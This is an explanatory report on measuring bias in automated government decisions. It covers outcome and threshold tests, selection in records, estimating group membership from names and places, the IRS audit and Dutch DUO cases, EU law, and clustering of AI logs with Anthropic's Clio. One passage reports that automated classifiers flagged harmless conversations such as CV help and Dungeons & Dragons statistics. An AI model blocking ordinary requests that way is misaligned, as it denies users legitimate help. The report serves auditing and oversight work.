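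If the model is right, the outcome test gave the wrong result in Raleigh. Officers there found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers. But the model estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, and white drivers when it was at least 9%, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think officers could more easily tell which Black drivers had contraband, perhaps because more of it was in plain view.

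*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applied the method outside policing, to a health service. The share of tests that came back positive could mislead there because infection rates were much higher among Black people.

Jung and colleagues point out that the method's answer depends partly on the assumed curves, which is its main weakness, and that few practitioners have the training to run it properly. The method also needs many offices that behave differently, and a national AI may have just one cut-off. But in that case the analyst may be able to read the cut-off in the system's settings and the risk scores in the decision log. The analyst would then still need to check whether a score means the same thing for both parties. If investigators find fraud in half of the party A cases that the AI scored at 50%, but in only 30% of the party B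 cases with that score, the AI is overstating the risk for party B's voters.

A simpler option combines the raw gap with the outcome test. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove that at least one of the two must point in the right direction if, as risk rises, the share of people at that risk who belong to a given group only ever rises or only ever falls. Under that condition, when the two tests agree, their conclusion is correct. For the benefits agency, this means that if the AI approves opposition claims less often than others, and the ones it approves prove valid more often, it is holding the opposition's districts to a higher standard.

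Gaebler and Goel applied both tests to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. Both tests indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people when deciding whom to search. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The results are also inconclusive for the invented fraud example, where the AI selected half of each party's voters, and for Black drivers in Raleigh.

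The combined test can fail if one group is much easier to judge than the other. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two imaginary police forces with identical records. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both tests therefore indicate bias against red drivers. This is correct for the first force, which searches red drivers when their chance of carrying contraband is above 30% and blue drivers when it is above 35%. But the second force uses cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue, so it is biased against blue drivers. The tests get the second force wrong because its blue drivers' risks vary more widely than its red drivers' risks.

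Something similar could happen with political groups. If one party's voters mostly have payslips and the other's are mostly farmers with irregular incomes, an AI might sort the first group's claims confidently but have difficulty telling the second group's apart. Gaebler and Goel found that their condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches, but nobody seems to have checked whether it holds for political parties.

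### When the records begin too late

All these tests assume the log includes everyone the system could have acted against. The Energy Department's list of 624 grants didn't, because officials had already narrowed it from 2,300. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) showed that this kind of omission can hide bias or even make it appear to run the other way.

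Suppose an agency has 1,000 claimants from each party, and its log begins when the AI opens a fraud investigation. In each group, 50 people have a serious discrepancy in their paperwork and 200 have a trivial one. The AI investigates serious discrepancies in both groups, but trivial ones only among the opposition's voters. It then suspends payments in 60% of the serious cases and 15% of the trivial ones.

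| | Government voters | Opposition voters |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated | 50 | 250 |
| Suspended | 30 | 60 |
| Suspended, as a share of those investigated | 60% | 24% |
| Suspended, as a share of all claimants | 3% | 6% |

The opposition's voters were twice as likely to lose their payments, but someone who had only the log would conclude that the AI was lenient towards the opposition.

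Knox and colleagues correct the gap in the log by adding the share of the second group's investigations that happened only because of bias, multiplied by the first group's suspension rate. Here the gap is 24 − 60 = −36 points. Bias caused 200 of the 250 opposition investigations, or 80%, and 80% of 60 is 48 points. The corrected effect is −36 + 48 = +12 points, so 30 of the 250 people lost their payments because of their party.

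They used the same reasoning to re-examine the economist Roland Fryer's study of about 5 million stops by New York police. A conventional analysis implied that racial bias led officers to handcuff about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people between 2003 and 2013. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

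These estimates depend heavily on how many stops were themselves discriminatory, and police records contain almost no information on this. Knox and colleagues used figures from earlier research, 32% of recorded stops of Black people and 35% of recorded stops of Hispanic people. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reported that their code had mistakenly used 35% for both groups, and that the error slightly changed some results but none of the substantive conclusions.

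They also assumed that discriminatory stops were no more likely to end in violence than other stops. This is plausible if the discriminatory stops are mostly for minor offenses like jaywalking. But if the officers who stop minorities unfairly are also the most violent, the records can exaggerate the bias instead of hiding it.

Two teams of researchers replied. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, accepted the problem and offered a correction that needs fewer assumptions. It multiplies the ratio of the two groups' rates in the records by how over-represented the second group is there. In the invented log, the opposition's suspension rate is 0.4 times the government voters' rate, and there are five opposition voters for every government voter, although the two groups are equally large. Multiplying 0.4 by 5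 gives the correct ratio, 2. For New York, Zhao and colleagues found that the uncorrected figures might understate the effect of race by a factor of ten or more. But they had to rely on population surveys, which don't measure how often officers encounter people of each race.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, were more optimistic about ordinary methods. They considered a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. Even if the arrests were biased, an analyst can measure the *prosecutor's* bias by comparing similar files, as long as the analyst has everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. In the invented log, the AI suspended 60% of the serious cases in both parties, so it showed no bias at that step. The analyst would have to leave out the trivial cases because they have no counterparts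 among the government's voters.

Knox and colleagues rejected this for police violence in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and an unrecorded suspicion can influence both decisions. They showed that comparing similar records then gives the right answer only if separate errors cancel exactly. Gaebler and colleagues first wrote that their results held whether one person or two made the decisions. In a later version of their paper, they conceded that cases with a single decision-maker are difficult, particularly police use of force.

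The two sides were partly answering different questions. Gaebler and colleagues' method can work for testing whether the suspension step is fair. It suits an AI with a complete log better than a police officer, because the log can hold everything the AI received, and the analyst can rerun a logged case with one detail changed. But an analysis of whether the opposition's voters lose their payments because of their party has to include the first step.

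The people to compare are easier to identify for a benefits or tax agency than for the police. The agency already has a list of everyone who claimed or filed a return, while nobody has a list of everyone an officer sees. Researchers have to approximate that list, for example with the data on people's movements discussed in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024).

Even a complete list of claimants may not show where the bias began. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) traced the likely source of racial bias to the police in New York, but to the public's emergency calls in New Orleans. A benefits agency that investigates anonymous tips could also be affected by the public's bias if one party's supporters report the other's.

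### Who has to explain the gap?

When a gap remains after the analyst has done all this, people disagree about whether the agency should have to justify it or its critics should still have to prove bias.

American law requires proof of intent in some cases and only proof of harm in others. Jung and colleagues explain that a constitutional claim of unequal treatment usually needs evidence beyond statistics, such as an official's admission of an improper motive. Under the *disparate impact* rules for employment and housing, an unjustified harm to a protected group can be enough. Duke Power lost its case even though the court found no evidence that it intended to discriminate. But those rules apply only in certain areas, and most anti-discrimination laws protect only listed characteristics such as skin colour, so they may not cover a gap between two parties' voters.

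The case for shifting the burden draws on an older theory about when courts should trust governments. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who thought judges should generally defer to elected representatives, but not when "the ins" block political change to keep "the outs" out. Katyal wants similar scrutiny for AI systems, mainly to protect minorities. A government that uses an AI to punish the other party's voters fits Ely's description at least as well. Another, more practical reason to shift the burden is that the agency has the log, the rules and the software, and its critics often don't.

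Nearly every government programme produces a gap between parties. Farm subsidies go to rural voters, and public transport grants go to cities. Katyal acknowledges that a disparity doesn't prove that a system's designer intended it. If every gap created a presumption of guilt, an agency might protect itself by approving weak claims in whichever districts were behind in approvals, which would also be partisan.

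The energy grants show the risk of leaving the burden of proof with critics. Judge Lin declined to halt the cancellations, and the department made its admission months later.

A duty to explain is much less drastic than a presumption of guilt. It could apply if a gap persists among people who qualify equally and only an implausibly strong hidden factor could account for it. The agency would have to identify the rule that produces the gap and show that the rule helps determine who qualifies. Duke Power couldn't show that about its diploma requirement, and a minister who imposed the tenancy rule on office 2 alone would probably struggle to show it too.

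## How can a partisan gap be measured when no record says how people vote?

To check whether an AI treats the opposition's voters worse, an analyst needs some way to tell who they are. The benefits agency could add a column for party to its decision log, which would make the comparison quick but would also let a vindictive minister pick out every opposition voter who relies on the agency for money. The next government could use the column the same way, as could anyone who stole the file.

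The analyst can avoid compiling that list by comparing places instead of people, estimating how likely each person is to support each party, or having another institution match the records and return only totals. All of these methods lose some information, sometimes so much that the analyst can't tell which party the AI favours.

### Places and people

Most democracies publish election results for small areas, and normally nobody can tell from them how any individual voted. These results are enough to tell whether a government favours the *places* that voted for it. For example, people could see, without guessing any grant recipient's politics, that the Energy Department had cut grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris.

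A claim about *people* needs more. Suppose 5,000 of the agency's claims come from neighbourhoods where 80% of claimants support the government and 20% support the opposition. The other 5,000 come from neighbourhoods with the reverse split. The AI approves 70% of claims in the government's neighbourhoods and 67% in the opposition's. The obvious conclusion is that opposition voters do worse, but the records are also consistent with this:

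| | Government voters approved | Opposition voters approved | All claimants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government neighbourhoods | 69% of 4,000 | 74% of 1,000 | 70% |
| Opposition neighbourhoods | 63% of 1,000 | 68% of 4,000 | 67% |
| Both | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.5% |

Here opposition voters do better than other residents, both within every neighbourhood and overall. This might happen if the AI penalised something common in the opposition's neighbourhoods, such as informal tenancies, while opposition voters in every neighbourhood were better than their neighbours at filling in forms. Statisticians use the term *ecological fallacy* for wrongly inferring how people fare from how their neighbourhoods fare.

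### Tax audits and race

The best example of measuring a gap without labels for group membership concerns race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares how often the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits Black taxpayers with how often it audits everyone else.

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race. A study of whether it audits Black taxpayers more often became possible after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023). Treasury economists worked with outside researchers, who saw only anonymised data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited about 780,000 of those returns in the ordinary way. The team also used nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010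 to 2014.

The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black, using their first name, surname and neighbourhood, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people. The calculation starts with the odds for the whole population and multiplies them by how much more likely Black people are than others to have each of these characteristics. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. If Black people are four times as likely as others to have a taxpayer's first name, twice as likely to have the surname and three times as likely to live in the neighbourhood, the odds become 12/88 × 4 × 2 × 3, or 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

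The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which Elzayn and colleagues admit is probably false. But they got similar results when they estimated race from neighbourhood alone. American regulators use a related method to check lenders for racial bias, as *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) describes.

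Counting everyone with more than a 50% chance of being Black as Black, and everyone else as not, puts some people in the wrong group. This tends to make the groups look more alike than they are. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that regressions based on imputed race can understate a gap in this way even when most of the guesses are right. These regressions can also show a gap where there is no discrimination.

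### Two estimates with the truth between them

Elzayn and colleagues used the probabilities directly, in two ways. Their *probabilistic* estimate splits each person between the groups, so that a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. If bᵢ is person i's probability, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited that person and 0 if it didn't, the estimated gap is:

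D_prob = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

Their *linear* estimate fits a straight line, Y = α + βb, where Y is a person's outcome and b is the probability that the person is Black. The slope β is the predicted gap between someone who is certainly Black (b = 1) and someone who certainly isn't (b = 0).

For the benefits agency, b is the probability that a claimant supports the opposition, which is 20% in one set of neighbourhoods and 80% in the other. The probabilistic estimate of the approval rate is 69.4% for government voters (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 67) and 67.6% for opposition voters, a gap of 1.8 points. The linear estimate of the gap is 5 points, because approvals fall by 3 points as opposition support rises by 60 points, and at that rate they would fall by 5 points over the full range from 0 to 100%.

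The probabilistic estimate is exactly right if the AI treats neighbours alike whatever their party. The linear estimate is exactly right if each party's voters do equally well in every neighbourhood, so that only party matters. Elzayn and colleagues proved how far each one is off when its assumption fails:

D_prob = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

D_linear = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

D is the true gap, and B is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Cov(Y, B | b) measures whether members fare differently from other people with the same estimated probability b of belonging to the group. Cov(Y, b | B) measures whether people with a higher b fare differently from other members of their own group. If both are positive on average, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

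For the agency, this means that opposition voters must do worse than government voters in the same neighbourhood, and each party's voters must do worse in opposition neighbourhoods. In the table above, opposition voters did better than their government-voting neighbours. The true gap was 1.4 points in their favour, outside the range of 1.8 to 5 points against them.

Elzayn and colleagues had some reason to expect both conditions to hold for taxes. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, for example, and unmarried people may be more likely to face an audit over who can claim a child. They could also check the conditions using voter records from North Carolina, which required voters to state their race when they registered until 1993 and has made it optional since. Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to these records by name and address, separately from the main analysis.

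Both covariances were positive in the matched records and too large to be due to chance. This remained true when the researchers weighted the records to resemble the whole country. They also found similar patterns in six other states.

The one exception was people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The researchers couldn't confirm both conditions for this group, and in North Carolina its true gap was slightly larger than the linear estimate, so the gap would have fallen outside the range.

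An analyst who doesn't trust the two conditions can drop them, but the answer may then be useless. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, developed bounds that allow for every pattern consistent with the data. For the agency, if as many approvals as possible went to opposition voters, the AI approved 87% of opposition voters and 50% of government voters. If as many as possible went to government voters, it approved 47% of opposition voters and 90% of government voters. The records are therefore consistent with anything from a 37-point advantage for opposition voters to a 43-point disadvantage. Elzayn and colleagues had the same problem with the tax data, where these bounds couldn't establish whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

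### Where the audit gap came from

The probabilistic estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. Black taxpayers therefore faced 2.9 to 4.7 times the audit rate of other taxpayers. The gaps were similar in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

The IRS audited EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit. But in the researchers' main breakdown, that explained only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. About 70% arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, although this share varies a lot with the method of calculation. An automated program that didn't use race selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns.

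The random audits helped to explain this. Ordinary audits only reveal errors by people the IRS chose to audit, while random ones show how common each error is among everybody. The researchers could therefore simulate other ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants:

| Whom the IRS audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
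| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if it knew them in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underpayments, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underpayments, if it knew them in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the audit target from overclaimed credits to total underpaid tax reversed the racial gap. Government documents describe the IRS's main EITC audit program as a search for people who claim credits they don't qualify for. The largest overclaims usually involved a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and Black taxpayers made that error more often. The largest total underpayments mostly involved unreported business income, and the taxpayers responsible were disproportionately not Black.

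The IRS has a practical reason to prefer the first kind of audit. Auditing an EITC return costs about $370 if it includes substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that switching targets would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold but detect extra underpayments worth far more than the extra cost.

The choice of target explained only part of the gap. If the IRS had known every overclaimed credit in advance, the gap among EITC claimants would still have been 1.1 points, compared with the actual 2.0. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims lacked the father's details more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

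A partisan minister could exploit the same mechanism by telling a tax AI to pursue the mistakes that city renters tend to make and ignore the ones that farmers make. Without random audits, nobody would know what mistakes the AI was missing among the farmers.

### Estimating party instead of race

Analysts in the United States have an unusual advantage because thirty states ask voters to declare a party when they register, according to *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025). North Carolina publishes voters' names, addresses, party registration and voting history, as *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) describes. In principle, the tax researchers could have compared audit rates for the registered Democrats and Republicans among their matched taxpayers, but they excluded all party and voting information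 from their analyses.

Party registration is an imperfect label because people can vote against the party they registered with, and many register with none. For voters without a recorded party, *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* combines survey data with the results from each precinct, a small voting area. Suppose 40% of a precinct votes for the opposition and, in surveys, young renters make up 20% of the opposition's supporters but only 10% of the government's. The odds that a young renter there supports the opposition are 40/60 × 2, or 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

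That estimate is barely better than a coin toss, and weak estimates make the range between the two methods very wide. The probabilistic estimate divided by the linear one equals Var(b) / [p(1 − p)], where p is the group's share of the whole population. This ratio is 1 if the analyst knows everyone's group for certain and close to 0 if everyone has nearly the same probability. It was 0.6 in the tax study. For the agency, it depends on how strongly the parties' voters are concentrated in different neighbourhoods:

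| Party split in each neighbourhood | Gap between neighbourhoods | Estimated gap between parties' voters |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 3 points | 2.4 to 3.75 points |
| 80–20 | 3 points | 1.8 to 5 points |
| 60–40 | 3 points | 0.6 to 15 points |

These ranges don't account for chance variation. The 3-point gap has a margin of error from 1.2 to 4.8 points, and including it widens the 80–20 range to between 0.7 and 8 points.

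More detailed data can help. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles elections, linked each registered voter to the results for their precinct and voting method to estimate the probability that they had backed the winner. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) uses other differences between precincts, such as poverty, education and home ownership. Its test data came from Florida, where the voter file records each person's party and race, so the researchers could check their estimates against those records.

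Election results are also an imperfect guide to whom an agency's claimants support, because the claimants in a neighbourhood may differ from its voters. A neighbourhood where 80% of voters support the government may have many claimants who support the opposition or can't vote at all. An independent polling organisation could check this by asking a few hundred claimants in each type of neighbourhood whom they support.

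Checking the two conditions would take a much larger survey, because the analyst would have to compare the parties' approval rates within each type of neighbourhood. Detecting a 3-point difference reliably requires about 3,750 people from each party, or three quarters of everyone who claims in a year. Some would lie or refuse to answer, particularly if they thought the agency might see their answers. In most countries, the analyst would probably have to argue that the conditions hold based on what is known about the AI's rules, and report the gap between places separately from any estimate about people.

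### Using a statistics office as a go-between

The Netherlands has tried a different approach, in which the auditors never learn anyone's personal characteristics. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple scoring rule to look for students who might be claiming it improperly. The rule gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate from the resulting list, often with a home visit.

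In 2023 journalists reported that a strikingly large share of the students contesting DUO's findings had a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that DUO didn't record migration background and that early investigations relied on surnames and estimates. The consulting firm PwC used migration statistics for each postcode, but couldn't say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way.

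Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, already had data on where students and their parents were born. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, explains how the office used it. For 1,401 groups of students, the office counted how many had each kind of background. A group might be vocational students of a certain age living 1 to 2 km from their parents, or all students whom staff had selected for a check. The office rounded its counts to the nearest ten and described only groups of more than ten people. DUO and Algorithm Audit received the totals, which covered more than 300,000 students.

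In the 2014 data, the scoring rule labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected the first group for home visits 6.2 times as often, and students in that group were three times as likely to receive a visit that turned up nothing wrong.

The staff's choices therefore added more to the disparity than the scoring rule did, so an audit of the software alone would have missed most of it. Even among students labelled high-risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, and suggested that their instructions could have produced the difference, for example by excluding shared student houses from visits.

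These figures had no errors from guessing people's backgrounds, and no sampling error because they covered every recipient on a given date. NL Times reported that DUO acknowledged the distortion was stronger than PwC's work had suggested. The government had already apologised, and it announced €61 million in compensation, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

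The totals could not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO had found more misuse among them, but it had also checked them far more often, and its random checks covered too few students to correct for that.

The same arrangement would be harder to use for party, because a statistics office knows where people were born but normally doesn't know how they vote. The office could label each claimant with their local election result, or in some American states their party registration, and return approval counts for groups of claimants. The agency wouldn't see these labels, but local results would still leave the analyst unsure how each person voted. Someone who combines enough totals may also be able to learn about individuals. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, is meant to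 control that risk.

### What European law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not process data on people's political opinions unless an exception applies. The same restriction covers the other "special categories" of personal data, which include health, ethnicity and religion. An estimate of someone's party probably counts too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the categories include data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly.

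The AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems, roughly the organisations that develop them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use a high-risk system without developing it, and to other AI systems. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, so a benefits agency that bought its AI from a company can now use the exception itself.

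Article 4a applies to all the special categories, which include political opinions. But the processing must also be strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Holstege and colleagues point out that the EU's anti-discrimination directives don't protect political opinions. The agency would do better to rely on fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on political opinion. This seems the natural reading, but the text is too new for courts to have settled the matter.

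The agency would also have to meet six conditions. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must limit reuse of the data and protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes. It must control and document who has access, and keep the data from all other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that is sooner, and record why it needed them.

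The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection authorities had also asked for this stricter standard, National Law Review reports. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

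The conditions favour something like the Dutch approach. If a statistics office can produce useful totals, an agency will struggle to argue that it strictly needs to know each claimant's party. The ban on sharing also appears to prevent the agency from giving party labels to an outside auditor, so only the agency could use them to investigate its decisions, and Article 4a doesn't oblige it to do so.

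## How does clustering find patterns nobody thought to look for?

All the comparisons so far require an analyst to choose the groups in advance, such as government and opposition voters, so they only find bias that somebody already suspects. If an AI treats tenants' unions badly and nobody thinks to compare them with other applicants, the evidence can go unnoticed in the decision log for years. Clustering the records can reveal this bias without anyone suspecting it first.

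*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how Anthropic's tool of the same name, since renamed Anthropic Insights, clusters conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The same steps could cluster the written reasons in a decision log.

### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a language model answer the same question about each one, such as what the user wanted. The model answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and places. Tamkin and colleagues call each extracted attribute a *facet*. Ordinary code can compute simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

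A second model turns each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they have few words in common, so "no proof of tenancy" and "the claimant did not supply a lease" should end up close together.

Clio then sorts the vectors into groups using a method called *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The software places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It moves each centre to the average of its vectors, reassigns the vectors, and continues until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres:

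J = Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector for record i, and μᵢ is the centre of the group that record i belongs to.

Suppose there are four records, each with one number instead of 768: 1, 2, 9 and 10. Two centres start at 1 and 2. The records at 2, 9 and 10 are nearest to the second centre, so it moves to their average, 7. The record at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so the first centre moves to 1.5 and the second to 9.5. After that nothing changes, and J has fallen from 113 to 1.

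K-means returns k groups whether or not the records fall into k kinds. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations vary continuously instead of forming separate clumps, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary.

A language model then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name captures what distinguishes the cluster. There can be thousands of clusters, so the model also sorts them under broader headings. In one example, 1,000 small clusters go under 100 headings, which go under 10 broader ones. An analyst can start with the 10 and work down, or colour a map of the clusters by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

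### Accuracy and cost in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, which they generated from 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful or unethical subjects, probably in part because Claude was evasive about them.

In both tests the researchers supplied the list of topics for the last step, so the results show that Clio can keep familiar topics apart, which is easier than discovering unfamiliar ones. When Clio generated its own headings, the researchers found most of them sensible but some too vague. For example, Clio put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered fixing technology problems.

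The researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Reading and summarising them accounted for $45 of that. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) each. If the benefits agency's 10,000 claims were ten times as long, the same calculation gives about $27 for the year. Checking the results would cost far more because people would have to do it.

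### Conversations that broke no rule

Clio's most relevant finding was a large cluster of requests from many different accounts for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them.

The cluster alone didn't prove this, because many people could have a legitimate interest in the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads and don't take automated action based on them alone.

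The spam network was also relatively easy to find, because its conversations resembled one another. Biased refusals might have nothing in common except the kind of person who receives them.

Anthropic also used Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections. A model first picked out conversations that related even loosely to American politics or voting. Clio clustered those, and staff reviewed the clusters for harms they hadn't anticipated. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy prohibits. Staff were looking for misuse by users, so their review doesn't show whether Claude itself favoured a party.

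Anthropic has also used Clio in a way that is closer to monitoring an AI's decisions, to check the automated classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often the classifiers had flagged conversations in it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers were also flagging requests for help with CVs, harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Someone planning tests for bias probably wouldn't have thought to check how the classifiers treated Dungeons & Dragons players.

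A benefits agency could do something similar by having experienced officials re-decide a sample of claims from each cluster. It could then investigate the clusters where the officials disagreed most with the AI.

### An invented permit office

Suppose a city uses an AI to decide 6,000 applications a year for events in its squares, parks and public halls. Of these, 600 are for protests and 5,400 are for other events. The AI refuses 20% of each group, so an analyst who compares only refusal rates will find no gap.

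The analyst then clusters the reasons given in the 1,200 refusal letters:

| Reason for refusal | Protests refused | Other events refused |
|---|---|---|
| Place already booked | 24 (4%) | 456 (8.4%) |
| Noise or late hours | 12 (2%) | 348 (6.4%) |
| Inadequate safety plan | 12 (2%) | 228 (4.2%) |
| Incomplete paperwork | 72 (12%) | 48 (0.9%) |
| All reasons | 120 (20%) | 1,080 (20%) |

The AI refuses protests for incomplete paperwork more than 13 times as often as other events. The overall refusal rates are equal only because protests have fewer problems with bookings, noise and safety.

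There could be an innocent explanation, since protest organisers often apply in a hurry and may forget more documents. The refusal letters can't settle this because they don't cover the incomplete applications that the AI approved. The analyst has to search the full log for every application with a missing document, whatever the outcome.

Suppose 90 applications for protests and 800 for other events were missing a document, about 15% of the applications in each group. The AI refused 72 of the 90 protest applications (80%) and 48 of the 800 others (6%), and asked the remaining applicants to send the missing document. Protest organisers were therefore no more likely than other applicants to leave out a document, but the AI usually refused them without giving them a chance to send it.

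Places and dates can help the analyst find the cause. If 65 of the 72 refusals came from two central districts and followed a change to the AI's instructions in March, the analyst should read those instructions next. An exact copy of Clio would help little here, because it removes place names and doesn't support analysis by geography. The city would have to attach the district from its log to each record.

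The analyst should also try clustering all 6,000 applications by the purpose of the event, rather than by the stated reason, and comparing refusal rates between clusters. This might reveal the pattern even if the AI gave every protest a different excuse, which would scatter those refusals across the original table so that no row stood out.

Anyone who looks through enough clusters will find some that look suspicious by chance. With 200 clusters and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the analyst can expect about 10 false alarms. The analyst should therefore test any suspicion on new applications that weren't used to form it.

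### Badly worded questions

Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams used the tool for their own research. A Stanford lab studied how people work with AI, an Oxford lab studied how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, studied how much time coding agents save. Each team analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions and received categories and counts, but never saw the conversations. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo.

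The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. The mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams couldn't because each new set of results needed a privacy review.

They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the answers with the original text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had caused this problem.

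One common mistake is to ask a question that forces an answer. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking what each conversation reveals about the user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting down. Similarly, an analyst who asked how each refusal reflects the applicant's politics would probably get a political explanation even when the applicant was refused over a missing payslip. It would be safer to ask what reason the letter gives, and to allow "none" as an answer.

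Cluster names can mislead too. The naming instructions slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". The 94% accuracy figure doesn't cover this kind of judgement, because the 2024 tests only used questions about conversation topics.

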